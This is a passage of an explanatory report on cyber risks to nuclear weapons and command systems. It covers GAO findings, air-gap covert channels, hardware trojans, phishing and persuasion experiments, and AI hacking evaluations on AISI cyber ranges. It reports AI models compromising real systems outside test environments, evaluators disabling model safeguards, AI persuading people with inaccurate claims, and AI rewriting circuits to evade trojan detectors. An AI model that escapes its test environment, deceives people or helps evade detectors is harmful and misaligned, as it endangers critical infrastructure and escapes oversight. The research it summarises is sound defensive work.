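Operational technology, the kind of equipment Stuxnet attacked, did worst. NNSA was managing it under rules written for office computers. These rules fit badly because, as GAO explains, industrial equipment may lack passwords, encryption or any record of errors. An initiative to write suitable rules began in 2018, but three years later officials still described it as in its "inception" phase.

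Suppliers were another weak point. NNSA's contractors have to oversee the cybersecurity of thousands of subcontractors, but three of the seven main contractors did not believe this was their job. In 2021 criminals attacked one subcontractor, Sol Oriens, and posted invoices for NNSA contracts online. The company saw no sign that classified information was involved.

NNSA also lacked a full list of its equipment. Officials estimated that the sites had more than 200,000 pieces of operational technology, about 46,000 of them at the Kansas City plant. In a June 2023 follow-up, GAO found that most sites had chosen a single system or component to assess, partly as a learning exercise, and that one assessment could take up to a year. Only the Nevada site had assessed all the systems behind its most important function and worked out how to reduce the risks. At that pace NNSA can't check everything,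 so it has to choose carefully which systems to assess. Without a complete list, it also can't rule out that some machines have connections they shouldn't.

NNSA was doing a little better with the IT inside its weapons. It had no inventory of this IT because it had not yet formally defined "nuclear weapons IT," but it did have detailed information on every component of each weapon. More seriously, it had no realistic model of how someone might attack the weapons by computer, though officials were working on one. Designers need such a model to decide what to defend against.

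By September 2024 NNSA had acted on all nine of the 2022 recommendations, according to GAO's tracking page. The evidence listed there is mainly new directives, plans and a budget case. These are progress for an agency whose problem was missing rules, but they don't show that the machines are now secure. Between January 2024 and May 2025, the Energy Department's inspector general looked at the department's unclassified systems at 29 locations, including NNSA's. ExchangeMonitor's *Inspector General says NNSA fixed some weaknesses in unclassified cyber program* (2025) reports that the sites had closed 19 of 63 recommendations from 2024, leaving 44 open.

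### The missile outage of 2010

An equipment fault can also lead investigators to weaknesses that an attacker could use. In October 2010, for example, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force at the time. The cause was a badly installed circuit card in one launch centre's computer. Five launch centres share each group of 50 missiles and take turns checking on them. The faulty computer sent its signals at the wrong times, which disrupted the other centres' messages.

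Nobody attacked the missiles, and officials said that an airborne command post could still have launched them. The fault showed that one part in one launch centre could cut off 50 missiles from their crews on the ground. An attacker would still have needed access to that equipment to cause the same failure.

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a prominent critic of US nuclear policy, wrote in the New York Times in 2017 that President Obama had ordered investigators to look for similar weaknesses. According to Blair, they found that internet connections at missile silos could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. His account contradicts the commander of the missile force, who had said it was secure partly because it had no internet connection. Blair relied on unnamed officials and the Air Force has not published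 the investigation, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Both could be right if the connections belonged to support equipment that the commander did not count as part of the weapon system.

### New connections in NC3

The United States is replacing much of its NC3 equipment, which dates largely from the Cold War. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) writes that moving from analogue to digital equipment brings greater speed and resilience but also new vulnerabilities. Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, points especially to networks and supply chains, where the old equipment had different problems or none.

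Replacing a simple analogue line with a digital one puts a computer at each end, where there may have been no software for an attacker to exploit. These computers need updates, so each new device adds a route for hostile code even if nobody connects it to anything else.

Networking increases the number of possible routes. Suppose a headquarters has a separate line to each of nine bases. A fault at one base has no direct path to another. If all ten sites join a shared network, any site can send data to any other, which makes 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 connected pairs instead of nine. Designers can block most of these routes, but they have to do it correctly and keep them blocked. GAO had warned in 2004 that building a military network on internet protocols would expose it to the same weaknesses that all internet users face.

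Other military projects will probably connect more systems to NC3. Hays writes that the new NC3 has to fit with a Pentagon plan to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services, and with a mixed network of satellites. Responsibility for NC3 is still divided among several organisations, which makes it harder for any one of them to keep track of every link.

The weapons themselves are also becoming more digital. The B61-12 bomb already has an electronic unit that manages detonation, and GAO reports that warheads with more digital designs are due to start entering the stockpile after 2030.

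Keeping the old equipment isn't safe either. Spare parts run out, and McGurk told Congress that industrial systems 10 to 30 years old often can't support modern protections. Digital equipment can encrypt messages, verify who sent them and keep logs. It can also stay off wider networks. The Air Force plans to replace the copper cables between its missile sites with optical fibre, and a dedicated fibre can be as isolated as the copper was. Digital equipment adds risk mainly through extra software and shared networks, which designers can limit by giving up some convenience.

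### Fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review covers the whole system, whereas ordinary audits usually cover one agency or one set of rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that campaigns for such reviews, describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic. They are meant to make nuclear weapons and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held its first between 1990 and 1992, under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in December 2021.

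Such a review should find flaws like the one Blair's article describes. In the 1990s, officials discovered that hackers could have broken into a naval radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines. The Navy then required crews to get confirmation from a second source before acting on an unexpected order. If Blair's account is accurate, this was better than only fixing the flaw, because it also protects against flaws that nobody has found.

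In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued that all nuclear-armed states should extend these reviews to AI. Past reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that people make the important judgements, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Williams thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. AI tools can affect many parts of a nuclear system at once, including how analysts read a warning, so checking hardware one piece at a time would miss much of their influence. Williams adds that AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

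The case for at least listing AI tools is strong. US Strategic Command already wants to bring AI into its nuclear systems, although its commander told Congress in 2025 that humans would stay in control of all critical actions. A reviewer could ask where each model runs, what data it receives and who can change it. NNSA's experience suggests that even answering these questions would take years if nobody keeps records from the start. Testing the models is harder, because no set of tests can cover every situation a crisis might produce. A review could still recommend procedures, like the Navy's second source, that limit the harm when a model is wrong.

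### What stays secret

Governments keep the most sensitive findings secret because a list of weaknesses would help attackers. GAO left out the names of the weapons, kept some examples vague, and offered Congress a classified briefing. The NRC publishes little about its security inspections beyond whether there were findings and roughly how serious they were. Chatham House's *The UK nuclear industry needs to take cybersecurity more seriously* (2023) criticises the British regulator's reports for rarely saying more than whether a site met the standard, which makes it very hard to know what is happening at Sellafield or at sites run by the power company EDF.

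Because of this secrecy, the published findings may overstate or understate the weaknesses of nuclear systems. Missile and command systems may be much better protected than the average weapon in GAO's sample, because their owners have worried about unauthorised use for decades. But the classified findings may be worse than the published ones, as Blair's two stories suggest. The public can read the results of break-in tests on unnamed weapons and paperwork reviews of nuclear ones, but no government has published the results of a full attempt to break into a working NC3 network.

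## Laboratory experiments on leaking signals, altered chips and staff behaviour

Outside researchers can't attack a working nuclear network, so they use office computers, commercial chips and volunteers to test single steps of an attack. These experiments show what is physically possible or how people tend to behave, but the conditions are often very different from those at a missile base or a reactor.

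### Leaking signals

Researchers can measure a physical version of the confinement problem, the difficulty of stopping a program from passing data to its owner. Malicious code on an isolated computer makes part of the machine give off heat, sound, light or radio waves in a pattern, which a nearby receiver turns back into data. Much of this work comes from Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *AIR-FI* (Guri, 2020) listed 21 such methods from several research groups. The newest of these made a computer with no wireless hardware give off signals that Wi-Fi devices several metres away could pick up.

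In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers install the malicious code themselves. A real attacker would first have to get the code onto the air-gapped system, and would usually also need an accomplice or a second infected device nearby. Most of the channels only carry data out, so they could help a spy but would not let an attacker send new instructions.

One of the slowest channels uses heat. In *BitWhisper*, Guri (2015) placed two infected office computers next to each other, as on the desk of someone who works on both a closed and an open network. One computer ran a heavy workload to heat up, and the other detected the change with its built-in temperature sensors. The channel worked at up to 40 centimetres and carried 1 to 8 bits an hour in either direction. In a demonstration, one computer sent the other a command to fire a toy rocket.

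In *HVACKer*, Mirsky, Guri and Elovici (2017) used a building's air conditioning to send commands to an air-gapped computer. Many air-conditioning systems are connected to the internet, so an attacker could take one over and change the room temperature by a few degrees at night. In a small office, with the air conditioner 3 metres from the computer, the researchers sent a 134-bit message at 40 bits an hour, which took about three and a half hours.

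Radio emissions can carry data much faster. *COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) reached 1,000 bits a second by varying a computer's workload, which changes the emissions from its power supply. A phone or laptop with a one-dollar antenna could receive them about 2 metres away. The code needed no administrator rights. The range depended heavily on the machine, though, and the signal from one of the three desktop computers had almost disappeared at 60 centimetres.

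*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026) described a channel that leaks data by switching USB devices on and off. An observer reads the data from the charging symbol on a connected phone or from the light on a mouse. The method carried between 0.2 and 1 bit a second and required administrator rights. It worked with both phones tested, but with only three of the ten combinations of computer and other USB device. The fastest version repeatedly disabled the mouse, so it would only suit a computer that nobody was using.

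Researchers have paid less attention to communication *into* isolated devices. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, showed that the wiring on an ordinary circuit board can act as an antenna. They tested 14 devices without using any radio receiver in them, and all 14 responded to radio signals. In the main test, a 20-watt transmitter sent 1,000 bits a second to a board 20 metres away, and 781 of 12,565 bits (6.2%) arrived wrong, which standard error correction could repair. The paper's headline figure of 100,000 bits a second comes from a separate check in which the signal pattern was still recognisable, not from a message sent over 20 metres.

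The table shows how long each channel would take to carry a 10-kilobyte file, which is roughly a few pages of plain text, or about 80,000 bits. The times assume the highest rate with no errors or interruptions.

| Experiment | Medium | Direction | Range | Highest rate | Time for 10 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guri, BitWhisper | Heat | Both | 40 cm | 8 bits an hour | 417 days |
| Mirsky and colleagues, HVACKer | Air conditioning | In | 3 m | 40 bits an hour | 83 days |
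| Guri, COVID-bit | Radio emissions | Out | About 2 m | 1,000 bits a second | 80 seconds |
| Staat and colleagues | Radio | In | 20 m | 1,000 bits a second | 80 seconds |
| Choi and colleagues, SPECTER | USB power control | Out | Connected phone, or within sight | 1 bit a second | 22 hours |

Actual transfers would take longer. COVID-bit, for example, sends every 32 bits of data in a 48-bit packet, which raises the 80 seconds to 120. At the top speed, about 1% of bits arrived wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that a packet's 32 data bits and 8 check bits all arrive intact is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of the packets would be spoiled, and the receiver has no way to have them resent. At 200 bits a second, transmissions from the three desktops had no errors, so a more realistic time for the file is ten minutes. An accomplice could easily wait that long within 2 metres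 of an office computer, but probably not in a guarded control room.

Some channels reach further. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a video cable can be made to emit signals that commercial receivers for LoRa, a long-range radio standard, can decode. The signals reached up to 87.5 metres and carried up to 21,600 bits a second, but not both at once. *LaserShark* (Kühnapfel, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) showed that data can be exchanged with office devices 25 metres away by pointing a laser at their indicator lights and watching the lights flicker. This channel carried 18,200 bits a second to the devices and 100,000 from them. It needs a clear line of sight, so it would not work from outside a windowless room. *ETHERLED* (Guri, 2022) used the lights on network sockets and put the possible range at tens to hundreds of metres, also with a line of sight.

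The published figures may be unreliable. Kühnapfel and colleagues list BitWhisper's range as 9 metres in their comparison of channels, more than twenty times the 40 centimetres in the original paper. Some tests also seem to have been very small. Guri (2025), in *SmartAttack*, sent data by ultrasound from a computer to an infected smartwatch more than 6 metres away, at up to 50 bits a second. Nearly all of the error rates are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that each test involved only about 24 bits. With one kind of speaker, transmission at the top speed failed completely at 8 metres but worked without errors at 9.

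An attacker can sometimes obtain data without malicious code. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security for devices connected to the nervous system, distinguishes covert channels, where a compromised device sends data deliberately, from side channels, where an uncompromised device leaks it by accident. Video cables are side channels. In *Deep-TEMPEST*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to reconstruct the text on a screen from the radio waves that an HDMI cable gives off. The network cut the share of wrongly read characters by more than 60 percentage points compared with earlier publicly available tools. This is the clearest case so far of AI improving an attack across an air gap, although the attack only reveals what is on the screen.

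Most of these channels would work much worse at a nuclear weapons site than in an office. Secure rooms usually ban personal phones and watches, and their walls or equipment may have metal shielding against emissions. Shielding also blocks signals from outside. Staat and colleagues tested bare circuit boards and found that a metal enclosure removed the effect they had discovered. Missile silos and launch centres are underground and protected against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and that protection should also stop weak radio signals. Offices, factories and contractors' buildings are easier targets. Even there, ESET's review of attacks on isolated networks found no confirmed use of a covert channel, probably because a USB stick carries far more data and is easier to use.

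Inbound channels are dangerous mainly because an attacker could use them to trigger hidden code. A few bits would be enough to make the code disable missiles during a war, and even 40 bits an hour would be fast enough if the attacker could plan a night ahead. But the signal would still have to get through the shielding.

### Altered chips

An attacker could tamper with the chip instead of the software. Most chip designers send their designs to outside factories, often abroad, and test the finished chips when they come back. These tests are meant to catch hardware trojans, which are hidden, deliberate changes to a chip.

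Becker and three colleagues (2013) presented a hardware trojan that adds nothing to the circuit. Manufacturers add small amounts of other materials, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. The researchers changed the dopants in a few existing transistors and left all the wiring as designed. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, the change was meant to go undetected under detailed optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good. One of the two designs they used was the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors.

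Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys. The altered generator still passed standard tests of randomness, but its 128-bit numbers could have as little as 32 bits of real unpredictability. An attacker who knew about the change would have to try about 4.3 billion possibilities (2³²), which an ordinary computer can do quickly, instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸ (2¹²⁸), which is more than any computer can try. The team worked from the design and did not manufacture an altered Intel chip.

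Like Thompson's tampered compiler, this trojan would keep working behind an air gap. But weak keys only help someone who can obtain the encrypted messages, so the trojan would be more useful against radio and cable links in NC3 than against a computer that sends nothing out.

The dopant change was easier to see than its inventors had assumed. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) made a test chip and distinguished its dopants with a scanning electron microscope. Such inspection usually requires taking the chip apart, so a buyer can inspect only a sample of the chips and has to trust the rest.

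How well sampling works depends on how the attacker tampers. If the factory alters a whole production run, a careful inspection of one chip could reveal it. If someone swaps altered chips into 1% of a delivery, a random sample of 50 chips has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of including a bad one. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of 299 chips, and warhead programmes may not buy many more than 299 units of a specialised part.

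Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, went further and had a working chip made with a trojan in it. According to the abstract, the malicious part can be as small as a single logic gate, among the hundreds of thousands or more in a processor. It stays inactive until a program carries out a sequence of operations that ordinary testing would almost never produce by chance. The program then gains full control of the machine. Communications of the ACM described the result as the point at which such attacks stopped being only theoretical.

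On an isolated computer, the attacker would still need a way to run that program, for instance from a USB stick. The trojan would then let even code with few permissions take over the whole machine. Formally verified software such as seL4 would not prevent this, because its proofs assume that the hardware works correctly.

Detection has improved since then. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with the design files. One group had made 40 small changes to the files so that they no longer matched the chips, and the other group found 37 of them. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit elements, few enough for people to check by hand.

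Comparing a chip with its design can't reveal a trojan that is already in the design. Researchers are using AI to find these trojans. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) cites TrojanLoC, a 2025 method that searches for trojans in the code that engineers write to describe a chip. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) deals with finding them after software has translated that code into a network of logic gates.

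AI detectors can also be fooled. In *AttackGNN*, Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2024) trained an AI system to rewrite circuits without changing what they do. The rewritten circuits always got past the trojan detector they tested. A detector that does well on known examples may therefore do badly against an attacker who can practise on a copy of it. A weapons laboratory could make such an attack harder by keeping its detector secret and combining it with physical inspection.

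These experiments fall some way short of sabotaging a warhead. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice, and the best-known claim since then, about Supermicro's server boards, remains unproven. An attacker would need access to the design or the factory years in advance and would have to know where each chip was going. Sandia makes many of the specialised chips for US warheads in its own factory, which removes the risk from foreign manufacturers but not from insiders. The commercial chips in servers, laptops and test equipment are more exposed and far more numerous.

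### Staff behaviour

*Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on USB sticks. The researchers left 297 drives in car parks, corridors, classrooms and other places on the University of Illinois campus. The files on the drives were harmless, but they contacted the researchers when someone opened them on a computer connected to the internet.

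People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on at least 135 (45%). The first report arrived within six minutes. The share that people plugged in lies between these two figures, because the researchers couldn't detect a drive that someone connected without opening a file, or one plugged into an isolated computer.

Most questionnaire respondents said they had wanted to find the drive's owner. People opened fewer files on drives with a return address attached, which fits that explanation. Training that only warns against carelessness may therefore fail to deter people who are trying to help.

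Students can use any drive they like on their own laptops, but plant staff have to follow rules on portable devices, and some critical machines have blocked or locked USB ports. The campus figure of 45% is therefore not an estimate for a control room. It does suggest that a plant needs barriers that work even when someone ignores the rules, as staff at the Japanese army headquarters did.

AI has made it cheaper to deceive people individually. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked a link. An AI system collected public information about each person, then wrote a message tailored to them.

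| Who wrote the email | Share of volunteers who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic spam, as a comparison | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the 54% for AI alone has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The experiment shows that AI emails worked much better than ordinary spam, but not whether they worked better or worse than the experts' emails. The AI systems also date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The main advantage for an attacker was speed, because the AI did research in minutes that would take a person much longer.

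Click rates vary greatly with the message and the audience. In 2025 Reuters and Heiding sent AI-written emails to 108 elderly volunteers, and about 11% clicked. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system for eight months. Fewer than 2% clicked on the least successful of ten test emails, but about 31% clicked on the most successful, which announced a change to the holiday policy. The failure rate among trained employees was only 1.7 percentage points lower than among untrained employees.

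The hospital study is probably the most useful of these for a nuclear operator, because it involved employees at work who did not expect a test. It suggests that training can't be the main defence. But a click on an office computer gives an attacker access to the office network at most. To reach the isolated side, the attacker still needs someone to carry a file across.

Experiments on persuasion test something closer to recruiting or manipulating an insider. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 1,242 people took an online quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants, who earned money for correct answers, followed the AI's advice about 68% of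 the time and the human's about 60%.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models mainly gave people a lot of factual claims, and those claims were wrong more often than those of less persuasive models. If this carries over to the workplace, a convincing mass of technical detail may be a greater danger to maintenance staff than flattery or psychological profiling.

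Clicking a link or changing an opinion is far from sabotage by vetted, supervised staff. A volunteer who gives a wrong quiz answer loses a little money, while a technician who sabotages a weapon risks decades in prison and has colleagues watching. No published experiment has tested whether an AI can persuade such a technician to do it, and an ethics board would probably not approve one. Most of the experiments also lasted only minutes. A real attempt could last months, giving the attacker time to build trust but also giving the target time to become suspicious and report it.

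Deceiving staff seems more realistic than winning them over. A technician who receives a forged work order and then a convincing call from a supposed supplier may load a harmful update, believing it is routine. Nuclear organisations often require two people for sensitive work, which helps if they judge the instruction separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance of accepting a forgery. If their judgements are independent, the chance that both accept it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the second person only checks the work against the same forged order, the chance is close to 5%. Calling the supplier on a number that both already know would restore most of the protection, whether a person or an AI wrote the order.

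## Tests of how well AI systems break into networks

In 2026, AI models took over practice networks that no earlier model had been able to take over, first a weakly defended one and then a hardened one. The testers gave the models a connection to these networks, so the tests show what a model can do once it is connected, but not whether it could get across an air gap.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

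The AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually quick at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic instead gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations so that they could strengthen their systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the cost of this scheme, called Project Glasswing, at more than $100 million.

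Mythos found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers during early evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security.

The age of that flaw matters for isolated networks, which often run old software. A mistake that went unnoticed for 27 years is probably in most versions released in that time, so a machine last updated a decade ago could well contain it. The flaw's age also supports James Gosler's conclusion about weapon components in the 1980s, that a long search that finds nothing doesn't prove a program is free of flaws. But such a flaw only helps an attacker who can get the right data to a machine running that software.

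Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's abilities. They pointed out, Epoch AI reports, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* quotes a letter to the US government in which more than 100 security experts and executives took a similar view, calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good". If they are right, defenders have more to worry about, because several companies' models can do the same work.

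### The first practice networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simplest tests are puzzles in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

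Each puzzle tests one skill. A real attack combines many steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers. The table gives the results on three of them.

| Range | What it simulates | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
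| The Last Ones | Same | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Network with operational technology | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Same | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

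The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and averaged 22 over its ten attempts. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If a model had the same independent chance of completing each of the 32 steps, it would need a chance of about 96.3% per step to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98.4% to finish 60%. But the improvement from 3 successes to 6 is, on its own, weak evidence that one model is better than the other, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, nearly one time in five.

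Cooling Tower is more relevant to nuclear sites because it includes operational technology, the kind of equipment that Stuxnet sabotaged at Natanz. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

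Attacking a range is much easier than repeating Stuxnet, because a model on a range can explore the network and correct its mistakes as it goes. The two early ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

The range results fit a wider trend. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not say by how much, because both models completed almost all of its tasks, the longest of which takes an expert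 only 12 hours.

### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building one, called Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. The test simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the simulated company's defences, which include separate sections for office work, administration and research, a dedicated computer for the most powerful accounts, and software that watches each machine for malicious activity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

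On earlier ranges such as *The Last Ones*, AISI had planted a chain of weaknesses for the models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Zero Energy had no intentionally planted route. The models received one objective, to gain administrative control of the research section, and no further help.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, made by OpenAI, succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

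Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that the model would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of that result. But even 78% would be a very high rate against a network that specialists had tried to secure. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

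Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. A state that stole a model or trained its own could do the same, but an ordinary customer could not.
- No person or AI system was watching for intruders. A typical run lasted most of a day, so an alert security team might have had time to stop it.
- One Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it did not work properly in the simulation. The range also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
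- The models had more access at the start than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

The router mistake let the models skip a step that AISI had meant to test, so the result is weaker evidence about their ability to get through a network's outer defences. But the models exploited an error that the builders had missed in five months of work, and real networks contain such errors too.

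AISI also warned that most organisations rely on cloud services, whereas Zero Energy ran entirely on its own machines. This makes the test more realistic for closed military or nuclear networks, which often cannot use outside services. These networks may also be further behind with updates than Zero Energy was. But they usually contain old and specialised equipment that the range did not have, which a model might find easier to attack or harder to understand.

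The result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking, the top level on its scale. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Other tests show limits to what AI systems can do. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The ratings can't be very precise, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, but its failures in the top category suggest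 that it still couldn't compromise some real targets in late 2026.

### Access that an air gap would remove

All of these ranges start after the attacker has got into the network; AISI describes them as chains of attack that "begin at the point of initial network access". The chance of a successful attack on an isolated network is the chance of crossing the gap multiplied by the chance of then succeeding inside. The ranges measure something close to the chance of succeeding inside, but they don't test whether an attacker can cross the gap.

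Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting code across the air gap and a 30% chance of succeeding after that, for an overall chance of 0.03%. If AI raised the second chance to 100%, the overall chance would rise to 0.1%, more than three times as high. Further progress at hacking inside networks could not raise it beyond that. Only a better way of crossing the gap could, such as deceiving staff more convincingly. The evidence on that kind of deception comes from quite different experiments.

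Even the second of these chances would probably be lower behind an air gap, because the models on Zero Energy had hours of live connection, and therefore of feedback. An attacker using such a model against an isolated network has three ways to make up for the lack of a connection, and none of them is easy.

One option is to carry the model into the isolated network. The strongest models run on racks of specialised chips in data centres, so nobody could run one on a technician's laptop or an industrial controller. Smaller models fit on ordinary computers but are less capable. The best models that anyone can download are catching up with the leading ones. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and a smaller one in early 2026. But the largest downloadable models need far more computing power than most isolated machines have, and a sudden heavy workload might attract attention.

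Attackers can also relay messages by USB stick, as the spying group GoldenJackal did at an embassy in Belarus. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 exchanges, each depending on the last reply, and the stick makes one round trip every working day. The attack would take about four years instead of 15 hours. A program inside the network could shorten this by handling some steps alone, but the model could not direct every move.

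The most practical way to use a model against an air-gapped system is to let it practise outside on a copy of the target and then carry in the finished code. Stuxnet's makers worked in roughly this way, and a $168 run on Zero Energy suggests that AI could do the programming much more cheaply than their team of developers. The attacker would still need to know what to copy. A model can help sort stolen documents, but it can't deduce how a secret plant has labelled its valves if no document mentions it.

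Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test ranges during security tests in the summer of 2026. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

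### The June 2026 test on classified systems

At a US Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Social media users soon turned his remark into a report that an AI had hacked the NSA.

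Later that month a US official gave the Associated Press a much narrower account, which KIRO 7 published as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together under Project Glasswing. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

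The difference matters because finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. The attacker still has to write an exploit that works on that system, deliver it and avoid detection. Some flaws can't be exploited, or allow only minor damage.

Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner's remark in The Economist, also warned against taking it literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted not adding caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

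Neither version describes a crossing of an air gap. The Next Web explains that the agencies were probing their own defences, so the testers presumably started with permission and a connection, both of which an outsider would lack. An expert quoted in IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) called the attack surface of classified networks "ridiculously low", meaning that outsiders have very few places to attack.

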